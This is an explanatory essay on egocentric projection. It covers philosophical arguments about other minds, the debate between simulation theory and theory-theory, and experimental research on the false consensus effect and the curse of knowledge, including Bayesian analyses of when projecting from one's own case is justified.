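# Egocentric projection: errors from modelling unlike minds on one's own

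## Using one's own mind as a model of another

Egocentric projection is the use of one's own thoughts, knowledge or wishes as evidence about somebody else's. People do it all the time and seldom notice. Psychologists know it mainly from the mistakes it causes. Philosophers came to it from the older problem of how anyone can know what goes on in another mind, or even that other minds exist.

A host whose guest comes in out of freezing rain puts the kettle on without asking. The host knows what it is like to be cold and wet, and the guess that the guest wants tea is nearly always right. Later, the host tells the guest to turn left at the old post office to reach the station. The building became a gym ten years ago and nothing on it shows that it was once a post office, so the guest walks past. Both times, the host used their own mind as a model of the guest's. This worked for the tea because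 both people dislike being cold and wet, but failed for the directions because only the host remembers the post office.

In this example the host is the predictor, the mind making the prediction, and the guest is the target, the mind being predicted. Both guesses are projections, so projection is not an error in itself. A projection error is the part of a wrong prediction that comes from giving one's own case too much weight, or from assuming that the target belongs to one's own kind. Psychologists have concentrated on three patterns. In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when predicting someone who knows less. Egocentric anchoring is starting from one's own answer and adjusting away from it, usually too little.

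### The argument from analogy

A person feels their own pain but only sees other people wince, so they need some reason to believe that others feel anything. John Stuart Mill gave one in 1865, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes. He argued that other people have bodies like one's own, which in one's own case are a precondition of feeling, and that they behave in ways that, in one's own case, feelings cause. Mill described a sequence of three steps: a change in the body, then a feeling, then outward behaviour. One can observe all three in oneself but only the first and last in others, so one infers the feeling. Mill thought this inference as legitimate as Newton's that the force holding the planets in their orbits is the force that brings down an apple.

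Bertrand Russell was one of the twentieth-century philosophers who took up the argument. Northoff (2013), in *Brain and self*, reduces it to a schema: another person shows behaviour X; in my own case, X goes with mental state M; so the other person is probably in M too.

The standard objection to using one's own mind as a model of another is that it generalises from a single case. A cook can judge a pot of soup from one spoonful because soup is much the same throughout, but a person who has only ever looked inside one mind does not know whether minds are that much alike.

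A. J. Ayer replied that the argument rests on many cases, since each of us has observed the link between mental states and behaviour countless times and in many settings. But all these observations come from the same person. They show only that the link is reliable within one mind, and the doubt was about whether it holds in others. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson argued instead that one case is enough if it establishes a causal link. Hyslop later explained that we should reason from like causes to like effects. If a certain state of my body produces pain in me, the same bodily state should produce pain in you. Reasoning from like behaviour to like causes would be a mistake, because another body might produce the same behaviour without any feeling. Hyslop's argument is better than Ayer's, but it works only as far as the two bodies are alike.

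Some philosophers avoid the analogy. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people may believe in other minds for the same reason physicists believe in electrons, because they best explain what is observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on other minds notes an advantage of this reasoning, which is that it allows for minds that think and feel differently from one's own, including those of other species. Andrew Melnyk objected that gross behaviour is too little evidence unless one adds what one knows from one's own case. If Melnyk is right, people still need their own case as a source of hypotheses about other minds, even if it doesn't prove them.

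### Humphrey's inner eye

Mill asked what justifies the inference, while Nicholas Humphrey, a British psychologist, asked why people are able to make it. Humphrey gave an evolutionary answer in essays of the 1970s and in *The Inner Eye* (1986). Humphrey had spent time with mountain gorillas in Rwanda and wondered what they needed their intelligence for, since food grew all around them and they had few enemies. Humphrey concluded that the hard problems in a gorilla's life come from other gorillas, because an animal that lives in a group has to anticipate rivals and allies who are also anticipating it.

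Working all that out from outward behaviour would be slow. An animal that could observe its own mental states could do it faster. It would notice that it feels fear before it flees and anger before it attacks, and it could then attribute the same states to its neighbours. On this hypothesis, introspection is the "inner eye", and it evolved because animals that knew themselves were better at reading others. Humphrey also suggested that play and dreams help by letting the young experience feelings they have not yet had in real situations, since one can only recognise in others what one has felt.

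This conjecture about the distant past is hard to test, but some evidence bears on it indirectly. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that if reading others depends on introspection, there should be creatures that can introspect but not read others, and patients who have lost the second ability while keeping the first. He finds neither. The lack of such creatures is only a small problem for Humphrey's account, since it holds that the two abilities would have spread together, but the lack of such patients is harder to explain. There is also reason to doubt how much introspection reveals. In the late 1960s the social psychologist Daryl Bem noticed that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions, and concluded that both were applying a general theory of behaviour. People may therefore predict others by consulting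 a self-model, a representation of their own states and dispositions, that is wrong in places.

Even perfect introspection would help someone understand another mind only if that mind works like their own. This is mostly true among gorillas, because a gorilla's neighbours belong to its own species and have much the same emotions. Natural selection could therefore favour using one's own mind as a model without adding any way to check whether the other mind is similar. A gorilla would reach a conclusion about a different kind of mind just as readily.

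### Simulation and theory

Since the 1980s philosophers and psychologists have argued about how people work out what others think, want and feel, an ability they call mindreading. There are two main positions. Theory-theorists hold that people apply a body of generalisations about minds, most of them tacit. One example is that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things equal, they will decide to take that action. Some theory-theorists think children learn these generalisations much as scientists do, by testing and revising hypotheses, and others think the core is innate. Simulation theorists hold that people mostly don't need such generalisations, because they can run their own minds on the other person's inputs. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published the idea in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its best-known defender.

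Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared mindreading by theory and by simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. Someone who predicts another person's behaviour by simulation doesn't need to build a model, because they use their own mind as one.

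Goldman divides the process into three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes in detail. A chess player might use this process to work out an opponent's next move.

1. The player imagines having the opponent's position and aims, and feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into the same decision-making machinery that normally picks the player's own moves.
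2. The machinery produces a pretend decision, and the player recognises by introspection what it is.
3. The player attributes that decision to the opponent.

In Gordon's account, which leaves out introspection, the player imagines being the opponent, asks only what is true of the board from the opponent's side, and reports the answer as the opponent's belief.

Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation was a separate method. He wrote in 1987 that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and asked himself what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on what he knew about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a bridge takes a theory of bridges, but one person can simulate another by running the same kind of process, because people are alike. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must be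 assuming this likeness, and that the assumption is already a small piece of theory. Simulationists replied that the likeness only has to exist, and the simulator doesn't have to assume it.

The reply preserves simulation as a distinct method, but if predictors don't have to believe that the other mind is like their own, they may not notice when it isn't. Heal and Goldman have also conceded that predicting a radically different mind requires a theory.

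### Quarantine failure

Simulation theorists assume that people by default attribute their own current mental states to others. This works well enough when both are in the same situation, but otherwise the predictor has to change the inputs to the simulation. Suppose someone who thinks candidate A is the obvious choice is predicting how an acquaintance will vote. The predictor may have to recall the acquaintance's remarks and habits, imagine having the outlook behind them, and set aside their own preferences during the simulation. Goldman calls this last step "quarantine". It takes effort and often fails. The predictor's own beliefs and desires then leak into the simulation and bias the prediction toward the predictor's own choice.

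Simulation theory makes the testable prediction that when quarantine fails, people who adjust their own perspective too little will judge others to be more like themselves than they are. O'Connell, Christakou and Chakrabarti (2015) count this as a key prediction in *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*. People do make such errors, the curse of knowledge being the usual example, so simulation theorists treat them as support. Shaun Gallagher had objected that people differ too much for simulation to explain our success in understanding one another. Defenders reply that people perceive and reason similarly enough for simulation to explain the successes, and that the failures are egocentric, as the theory implies.

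A simulation can also go wrong when quarantine succeeds. A predictor could set aside all their own beliefs and desires, put in exactly the target's, and still get the wrong answer, because the predictor's machinery turns those inputs into a decision, and it may work differently from the target's. In Heal's example, the target has taken a drug. Imagining having taken it will not reveal its effects on the target, so the predictor has to know something about the drug. Trying harder to take the target's perspective is a remedy for leakage, but it does not correct for a difference in machinery.

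### Errors that simulation would not produce

In *Against simulation* (2005), Rebecca Saxe argued that many mistakes people make about other minds are not the kind that simulation would produce. She began with an example about a spiral water slide. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves the slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving through the air. Someone who tested the question with a scale model might misread the landing spot, but their errors would scatter around the true answer. Errors that all go in one direction point to a false theory, in this case a folk theory of motion.

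Saxe finds the same pattern in children's reasoning about beliefs. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat before a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watched a bead from the round dish go into an opaque bag, under cover, but only the child knew that it was green. The child was then asked what colour the adult thought it was. The right answer is that the adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green, but most of the children said red. Children who simulated the adult well would have said that the adult didn't know, and children who projected their own knowledge would have said green. The answer "red" follows from the rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. No child said yellow, so the children were not guessing at random.

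In a second example, this time with adults, Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. The spouses claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. Yet each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad, and students who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly. The spouses would have been right if they had assumed that their partner would answer as even-handedly as they did. Instead, they seem to have relied on a common belief that other people are vain.

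Saxe's other adult cases are less decisive. People overestimate how rational others are, which is why Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience still shock. A simulationist can answer that someone who only imagines the experiment does not feel the pressure that Milgram's subjects felt, so the simulation has the wrong inputs. Saxe responds that the theory must then explain why the inputs go wrong in this particular pattern, making people's judgments of others too generous in some cases and too cynical in others. But Saxe also notes that people overrate their own rationality. Someone who projects this flattering self-model onto others will make the same mistake, so the mistake counts against simulation only if simulation strictly means running one's actual mental processes.

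Another of Saxe's arguments rests on a developmental timetable that is no longer secure. Saxe observed that two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own but take at least another year to do the same with beliefs, although they have had both desires and beliefs all along. In the same year, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants look longer when an actor reaches for a toy somewhere other than where she falsely believes it to be. Researchers still dispute whether those infants represent beliefs.

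Saxe argued against pure simulation, in which the predictor's mind resonates with the other's without using any beliefs about minds. Saxe accepts that simulation easily explains the curse of knowledge, and allows for a hybrid in which a theory of mind sets up the simulation and corrects it. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers simulationist explanations of both the children's errors and the adults'. Most researchers now favour some hybrid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation, but they disagree about how much simulation and theory each contribute. Whichever hybrid is right, the marriage study shows that people can also misjudge others by projecting too little, so a wrong prediction about another mind is not necessarily a projection error.

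### Bias and accuracy

A prediction that leans towards the self is not necessarily wrong. Suppose Ana likes her food at 7 on a ten-point scale of spiciness and, knowing nothing about Ben, guesses that he does too. If he does, her guess is both entirely egocentric and exactly right. If she had relied on a stereotype and guessed 4, she would have shown no lean towards herself but missed by three points. Researchers measure bias by how closely predictions follow the predictor's own position, and accuracy by how close they come to the target's.

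Wundrack and Specht (2023), in *Mindful self-focus*, argue that egocentric bias and accuracy are not opposites, since someone can be right for the "wrong" reason. When information is scarce, a bias towards oneself can even improve a guess. Most tests of mindreading measure either bias or accuracy, so a study of bias cannot show whether more egocentric people understand others less well. Their own study measured accuracy by asking 543 people 44 questions, at points throughout a 15-minute film, about what its four characters thought, felt and intended. More self-focused participants, judged by how they completed sentences such as "If only I could …", did not do worse overall. Among participants who were also attentive to the present moment, the more self-focused did slightly better. The effect was tiny, with the model accounting for about one per cent of the differences in score, and the correlation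 cannot show causation. Still, the results do not support the common assumption that thinking about oneself gets in the way of understanding others.

So the important question is how much weight people, or any other predictors, give their own case compared with how much it deserves, given the real similarity between the two minds. Showing that they consult themselves is not enough. Mind-space, a framework that represents each mind as a point in a space with many dimensions, is one way to try to state that similarity precisely. The distance between two people from the same town is usually small, but it may be far larger when a person predicts an AI system or a language model predicts a person. How does the error grow as predictor and target become less alike, and is there a point beyond which a mind that models others on itself must be systematically wrong?

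## The false consensus effect and when it is an error

Ross, Greene and House named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), demonstrated it in four studies of Stanford University students, and called it an egocentric bias. Whether it is a bias depends on how much people can properly infer about others from a single case, their own.

### Four stories and a sandwich board

In the first study, 320 undergraduates each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. You say you do, and he reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks to use the film in a television commercial. The other choices were between writing a term paper alone or in a group of three with a shared grade, between paying a $20 speeding fine and contesting it in court, and between the two sides of a referendum on the space programme.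 The students first estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then said which they would take themselves.

| Choice | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 75.6% | 57.3% | 66% |
| Write the term paper alone | 67.4% | 45.9% | 80% |
| Pay the speeding fine | 71.8% | 51.7% | 46% |
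| Take the first side in the referendum | 47.9% | 39.0% | 40% |

Students who chose the first option estimated, on average, that 65.7 per cent of their peers would also choose it, while students who rejected it estimated 48.5 per cent. This 17-point gap is the false consensus effect.

The measure compares two groups' estimates with each other, not with the true figure. In the term-paper story, students who preferred to write alone underestimated support for their choice, guessing 67 per cent when the true figure was 80. The story is still a clear case of false consensus, because students who preferred to work in groups gave a lower estimate of how many would choose to write alone. Ross and colleagues were explicit that the claim is relative. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he should find it a little less odd than other people do.

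Answers about imaginary situations might not carry over to real ones, so Ross and colleagues also tested 80 students with a real request. An experimenter asked each student to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to tally people's comments. Students who refused would still get their course credit. The 48 who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would agree, while the 32 who refused estimated 33 per cent. Another 104 students, who only read about the request, gave almost the same estimates, 61 and 30 per cent. In each study both groups believed they were in the majority, so at least one group was wrong.

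Students' own choices also affected how they judged character. Those who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who wore it than about someone who declined, while those who had agreed drew slightly stronger conclusions about the person who declined. People seem to find a choice more revealing when they would have chosen differently, which makes sense if they also believe that the choice is rare.

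In another study, 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items and estimated how many college students would answer the same way. On 32 of the items, students who gave an answer thought it was more common than other students did, though many of the differences were small. Students who considered themselves shy estimated that 46 per cent of students were shy, while those who did not estimated 36 per cent. The effect was strong for political expectations, such as whether anyone would discover extraterrestrial life by the year 2000, and weak for everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching television.

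Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mix with others like themselves, and they find their own choice easier to imagine than its opposite. They also fill in missing details. A student who pictures a charming man outside the supermarket will expect to sign and expect others to do the same, while a student who pictures a pushy one will expect the reverse. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last idea, because it found larger effects on items that leave more room for interpretation. To that extent, the two groups are answering different questions, and their mistake is to overlook that others may have understood the question differently.

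The effect is well established. In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.31, according to the textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Most effects were weaker than in the original studies, and the median fell from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.15, but the false consensus effect was stronger. In the supermarket story, signers estimated that 69 per cent of people would sign, while refusers estimated 43 per cent. This was an effect of 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 in the original. In the speeding-fine story the estimates were 72 and 49 per cent, and the effect was also larger than in 1977.

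### A sample of one

Two people each draw a chip from an urn of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. One draws blue, the other draws red, and neither sees the other's chip. If both then estimate how many chips are blue, the one who drew blue should give the higher number. At least one of them will be wrong, but neither has reasoned badly, because each has used the only evidence available. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the Stanford students were in the same position, since each had observed one member of the population, themselves. Dawes (1999) later argued from correlation that if what is common in a group predicts what its members do, then what one member does also predicts what is common, even when that member is oneself.

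Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the gap that such reasoning would produce. Let *p* be the share of people who choose A, and suppose a predictor starts with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. The predictor then finds that they themselves choose A. That was more likely to happen if *p* is high, so each value of *p* gains or loses probability in proportion to *p* itself. The new distribution has density 2*p*, and its average is

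∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

A predictor who chooses B ends up with density 2(1 − *p*), which has an average of 1/3. So a predictor who chooses A should estimate that 67 per cent choose A, and one who chooses B should estimate 33 per cent. This unbiased gap of 33 points is roughly twice the average gap in the four stories and also larger than the sandwich-board gap of 29 points. With the "Repent" sign alone the gap was 40 points, but two groups of only 20 students are too few to show that the excess over 33 points is real.

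For larger samples, the same calculation gives a best estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations, of which *k* were A. Suppose both predictors learn what 20 other people chose, and the 20 split evenly. Counting their own choice, the first predictor has seen 11 choices of A out of 21 and should estimate 12/23, or 52 per cent. The second has seen 10 out of 21 and should estimate 11/23, or 48 per cent. The justified gap has shrunk from 33 points to about 4. It would be the same size however the 20 had split, because the two predictors would still differ by only one observation in 21.

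The uniform prior suits someone who knows nothing about the group, but students know something about other students. For the standard family of priors, if predictors' background knowledge is equivalent to *N* observations, there should be a gap of 1/(*N* + 1) between the estimates of people who chose differently. The uniform prior counts as *N* = 2, and the gap in the four stories corresponds to an *N* of about 5. One could argue that students should be much better informed than that because they have met hundreds of others, or that this experience helps little because few of those others had ever been asked to appear in a supermarket commercial. The 1977 data cannot settle this, because nobody measured what the students already knew.

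Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* shows that the argument holds even if nobody counts cases. Suppose that some unknown fact about a population inclines each member the same way with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Someone inclined towards option A should then think it 68 per cent likely that the next person is too, which is the chance that both follow the common tendency (0.8²) plus the chance that both depart from it (0.2²). Vanberg's everyday example is tasting an unfamiliar food. My own reaction is evidence of how others will react, because we share a species and culture, and it would be odd to ignore it.

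Projection of this kind also tends to work. On any question with two answers, more people are in the majority than in the minority, so people who assume they are in the majority will be right more often than wrong. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how much projection helps by asking people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their own spouse. Hoch calculated how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes, considering what else they knew about the target. He found that 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had projected more, including some who already overestimated how much others agreed with them, because they were poor at finding and using other information.

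Among those predicting consumers, 63 per cent projected too much, compared with 24 per cent of those predicting spouses and 16 per cent of those predicting fellow students. The urn argument assumes that the predictor is effectively a random draw from the group being predicted. A graduate student is close to a random draw from graduate students, but not from married American consumers.

### The truly false consensus effect

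If projection is sound inference from a small sample, it should change as people get more evidence. Vanberg predicts that the effect should disappear once people have played a game repeatedly and seen what others do. Krueger and Clement (1994) had already run related tests in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. They accepted that people should project to some extent and asked whether people project too much.

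Krueger and Clement needed a measure that separates justified projection from excessive projection. For each person, they took many statements and calculated the error on each one by subtracting the percentage of people who actually agree from the person's estimate. They then correlated these errors with the person's own answers. A rational predictor has already used all the information in their own answers, so the remaining errors should on average be uncorrelated with them. If someone overestimates support for the statements they agree with, relative to the ones they reject, they have projected too much. Krueger and Clement called this the truly false consensus effect.

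In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry" and "I would like to be a singer". They later estimated what percentage of American adults would agree with each. Krueger and Clement chose conditions that earlier research had linked to small effects: they used many statements, asked about a broad population, and had students give their own answers before their estimates. They also tested two ways to reduce the effect. One group read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others agree, and was asked to bear this in mind. A second group saw the true percentage after every estimate. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

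On all 40 statements, people who agreed gave higher average estimates than people who did not. The gap averaged 13 points with no remedy, 12 with the warning, 11 with the true percentages and 9 with both, but the differences between these gaps were too small to be reliable. People's errors still correlated with their own answers, at 0.16 on average, and neither remedy reduced this correlation. Feedback did teach students to avoid extreme estimates, which cut their average miss from about 22 points to about 19.

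This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks. Knowing the true figure for liking poetry doesn't help a student estimate how many people would like to be singers, so the feedback could correct only a general habit, not a particular estimate. The students were also predicting the answers of American adults, a group to which they only partly belonged. For percentages as spread out as these, a randomly chosen adult's answers should correlate at about 0.32 with those of adults in general. The students' answers correlated at 0.18. Some of their error may therefore have come from assuming that American adults were like them, rather than from failing to weigh evidence.

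The same data also show why it would be a mistake to stop projecting. The students' estimates correlated only slightly with the truth (0.07), and when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01. Without projection, the estimates would have had almost no accuracy. But the students had no sense of how typical they were. Those with unusual answers projected just as strongly as those with representative answers, and so made larger errors.

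In the second experiment, people received one piece of evidence besides their own answer. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and estimated what percentage of others would agree. They then saw on a computer the answer of another student, supposedly drawn at random, and predicted that student's estimate. They expected the other student to be biased, predicting an estimate of 66 per cent from someone who agreed and 48 per cent from someone who disagreed. They then gave their own estimate again.

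Statistically, a student's own answer and another student's answer are equally informative, so when they conflict they should cancel out, regardless of which is the student's own. But students who agreed while the other disagreed estimated 59 per cent, and students who disagreed while the other agreed estimated 47 per cent. Overall, a student's own answer shifted the final estimate by 21 points, and the other student's by less than 10. Students could see that someone else's estimate would follow that person's own opinion, but they did not correct for the same tendency in their own estimates.

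In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many of the Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed, and revised their estimate each time. Students who said they would have worn the sign themselves started with estimates about 20 percentage points higher than those who said they would not. After imagining 20 participants who had agreed, the two groups were still 15 points apart, at 67 and 52 per cent.

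The Bayesian defence cannot explain this result. A starting gap of 20 points is well within the 33 that a uniform prior allows, and is no more evidence of bias than the 1977 gap. After 20 further observations, the justified gap is about 4 points. (Krueger and Clement put it at 4.55, because they count the student's own choice as one of the 20.) This conclusion does not depend on the uniform prior. A starting gap of 20 points fits people whose background knowledge was worth about four observations, and their gap should also have fallen to about 4 points after 20 more. The two groups had the same information about 20 strangers and differed only in their own choice, yet they behaved as if that one case still counted for nearly as much as it had at the start.

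Krueger and Clement conclude that people treat information about themselves as special. Another 97 students did a parallel task with chips from an urn, and most did not change their estimate after the first blue chip. Hearing about one compliant stranger did not change the estimates in the sandwich-board task either. People seem to give a single observation little weight unless it is about themselves. On these figures, they give their own choice roughly the weight it deserves when it is their only evidence. Their error is to give too little weight to other evidence when they receive it.

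Another explanation for the result is that the students distrusted the sample of 20 strangers. If they suspected that a unanimous sample was invented or hand-picked, they had reason to discount it, and the original gap would then remain even if they gave their own answers no special weight. Krueger and Clement point out that if the students' final estimates had been right, a run of 20 out of 20 would have had at most about a 3 in 10,000 chance. They read this as a sign that people use samples badly, but students who distrusted the sample could be expected to give similar estimates. The second experiment is less open to this objection, because it is plausible that one student would disagree with another.

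### False uniqueness

People who hold a view sometimes show the opposite effect, which psychologists call false uniqueness, and think the view is rarer than other people do. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, argue that which effect appears can depend on the wording of the question. They asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking daily or having lacked money for food in the past year. Some estimated how many people have each characteristic, some how many do not, and some both. When people who had lacked money for food estimated how many others had, they gave lower figures than everyone else, which is false uniqueness. They showed false consensus when they estimated how many had not, or gave both figures.

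Galesic and colleagues explain this by incomplete recall. Suppose half the people you know smoke, and you can recall only four in five of the people a question asks about. You will say that 40 per cent smoke if asked about smokers, but that 40 per cent don't if asked about non-smokers, which implies that 60 per cent do. The estimate moves by 20 points even though your opinion of smokers hasn't changed. The reversal for food money rests on very few people, since only 18 per cent of the sample had gone without, and the researchers divided them among three question formats. The two formats that most studies use gave similar results, both in the direction of false consensus. So question wording can distort the size of the effect, but it is unlikely to have created it.

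Other researchers use "false uniqueness" to mean the belief that one's own view or trait is rarer than it really is. This definition compares an estimate with the truth, so a person can show false uniqueness and contribute to a false consensus effect at the same time, as the Stanford students who preferred to write their papers alone did. Jerry Suls and C. K. Wan proposed that people underestimate how many others share their good qualities because being exceptional is flattering, though later evidence for this motive was inconsistent. *On the Reduction of Self-Other Asymmetries* (Krueger, 2002) reviews evidence that projection reduces false uniqueness, presumably because people who credit others with their own virtues have less reason to feel exceptional.

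### Projecting a pattern of traits

Critcher and Dunning (2009), in *Egocentric Pattern Projection*, found that people project the way their traits fit together, as well as single choices, opinions and traits. In their example, Rudy is creative, outgoing and untidy. When he hears that Fred is creative, he supposes that Fred is also outgoing and untidy. When he hears that Mike is not creative, he supposes that Mike is reserved and neat. Rudy uses himself as the model for both men, even though he pictures Mike as his opposite. A study that only measured whether Rudy expects others to share his traits would miss his projection onto Mike.

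Critcher and Dunning asked 89 Cornell University students to rate themselves on 11 traits, and then to estimate, for all 55 pairs, how likely a person with one trait was to have the other. Students who rated themselves similarly on two traits tended to believe that the two go together in people generally. The students also rated their first-year roommate, whom the university had assigned at random. When the researchers compared different students' beliefs about the same pair of traits, the similarity of a student's two self-ratings predicted those beliefs, but the similarity of the roommate's two ratings did not. The effect was small, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.09, where 1 would mean that beliefs followed the self exactly.

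In a later study, 159 students read short sketches of strangers, for instance of someone very idealistic or not idealistic at all, and rated them on other traits. The same pattern appeared for both kinds of stranger, again weakly, and again the roommate had no detectable influence. Like the experiment with one disagreeing student, this study compared the influence of the self with that of one other person, and the self counted for more. It is harder here to say how much of the difference is an error, because people know their own personality from far more situations than they know a roommate's, and so have some reason to trust it more as a guide to which traits go together. But how traits combine in one person is still poor evidence of how they combine in everyone else.

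## The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know an answer to overestimate how close others will come to it. For example, a reader who has finished a detective novel may expect a friend on page 50 to suspect the culprit, though the reader has learned almost nothing about the friend's suspicions. A student who would agree to wear a sandwich board, by contrast, has learned something about how many other students would agree, because the student belongs to the same group.

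The curse of knowledge differs from the false consensus effect in how much weight people should give their own case. People's knowledge, like their choices, can be evidence about others who might share it. Someone who has heard an election result has some reason to think that the neighbours have heard it. But a predictor who knows that the target lacks the information should give it no weight.

People also make this error only when they know more than the person they are judging. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds judged whether a puppet called Percy knew what was inside some toys. Percy had looked inside one set and not the other. The children overestimated Percy's knowledge when they had seen the contents themselves, but did not underestimate it when they hadn't. If they had assumed that everyone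 shares their state of mind, they would have made both mistakes.

### Forecasting a forecast

Economists who study markets where one side knows more, such as the used-car market, usually assume that the better-informed side can work out what the other side thinks. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They called the error the "curse of knowledge", a name Robin Hogarth suggested.

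Fifty-one students at the Wharton School, a business school in Philadelphia, read investment reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's earnings per share for 1980. Other students later read the same reports, with the actual 1980 earnings added, and estimated the first group's average prediction. They were paid for coming within 10 per cent of that average, so they had a financial reason to ignore the actual earnings.

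Camerer and colleagues described the answers with a weighted average:

prediction = *w* × informed estimate + (1 − *w*) × uninformed estimate

Here the informed estimate is simply the actual earnings, and the uninformed estimate is what the first group predicted. The projection weight *w* is 0 if the predictor ignores the extra knowledge completely, and 1 if the predictor assumes that everyone has it. By a rule of probability called the law of iterated expectations, it should be 0. If *I*₀ is what the first group knew and *I*₁ is that plus the actual earnings, then

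E[E(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = E(*X* | *I*₀).

In words, someone who knows everything the other person knows, and more, should predict the other's forecast from the shared part alone.

One of the eight companies, the energy firm Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Suppose the uninformed students predicted $3.46 on average for 1980, and a student who has seen the $3.66 guesses that they predicted $3.56. The actual figure is 20 cents above the average prediction and the guess is 10 cents above it, so *w* is 10/20, or 0.5. If this student then pays $3.56 for an asset worth whatever the uninformed students predicted on average, the student loses 10 cents. A student who had not seen the actual earnings would have no reason to overpay.

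One sentence in the report on Diamond Shamrock may explain such a guess. According to it, the purchase of a coal company, Falcon Seaboard, had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Adding 30 cents to $3.37 gives $3.67, almost exactly the right answer. The sentence is one detail among many, and it stands out only to someone who already knows that earnings rose by about 30 cents. But a student who knows the answer may think any careful reader would have added the 30 cents.

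Thirty-two business students at the University of Chicago made these estimates individually, and their answers were biased towards the actual earnings. Thirteen of them learned the first group's true average after each guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who did not. Another 31 Chicago students estimated the first group's average without seeing the actual earnings. Their answers varied around the right figure but were not biased in either direction, so the task was manageable and the extra knowledge caused the bias.

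Camerer and colleagues tested whether a market would correct the error, since traders who make it lose money. They had two groups of nine Wharton students, who knew the actual earnings, trade assets that paid out what the uninformed group had predicted. Prices settled between the informed and uninformed estimates, and were precise enough to rule out weights of both 0 and 1. They plotted *w* for each company but gave no overall figure, and concluded that trading cut *w* by about half. In the Diamond Shamrock example, that would lower *w* from 0.5 to 0.25 and the guess from $3.56 to $3.51.

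The halving is a rough estimate. The difference between traders and individuals was statistically reliable for only three of the eight companies, and the two groups of students came from different universities and earned different amounts for a good guess. Camerer and colleagues suggest that markets help because less biased traders are more active. These traders did make about 56 per cent of the bids, offers and acceptances, slightly more than their share.

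It may also be reasonable for *w* to be slightly above 0. The law of iterated expectations applies here only if the predictor can reconstruct the uninformed forecast exactly. Someone unsure how students would read a report could reasonably treat the actual earnings as a weak clue, since informed guesses about a company tend to fall near the truth. The experiment doesn't show how much of the measured weight this would justify, but it is probably not much, because the students who had no such clue got the average about right.

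### Tappers and experts

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, which most people know from retellings such as The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. Newton asked some participants, the tappers, to choose from a list of well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday", and tap the song's rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would succeed half the time. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, the listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5 per cent.

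A tapper cannot help hearing the tune while tapping, but the listener hears only a series of knocks. If the tapper's own recognition rate is taken as 100 per cent and the listeners' as 2.5 per cent, a prediction of 50 per cent gives a *w* of 47.5/97.5, or about 0.49. This figure probably overstates the curse, because the tappers may also not have known how hard it is to recognise any song from its rhythm, a mistake that people who don't know the song could make too. To separate the two errors, one would have to compare the tappers' predictions with those of people who heard the taps without knowing the song.

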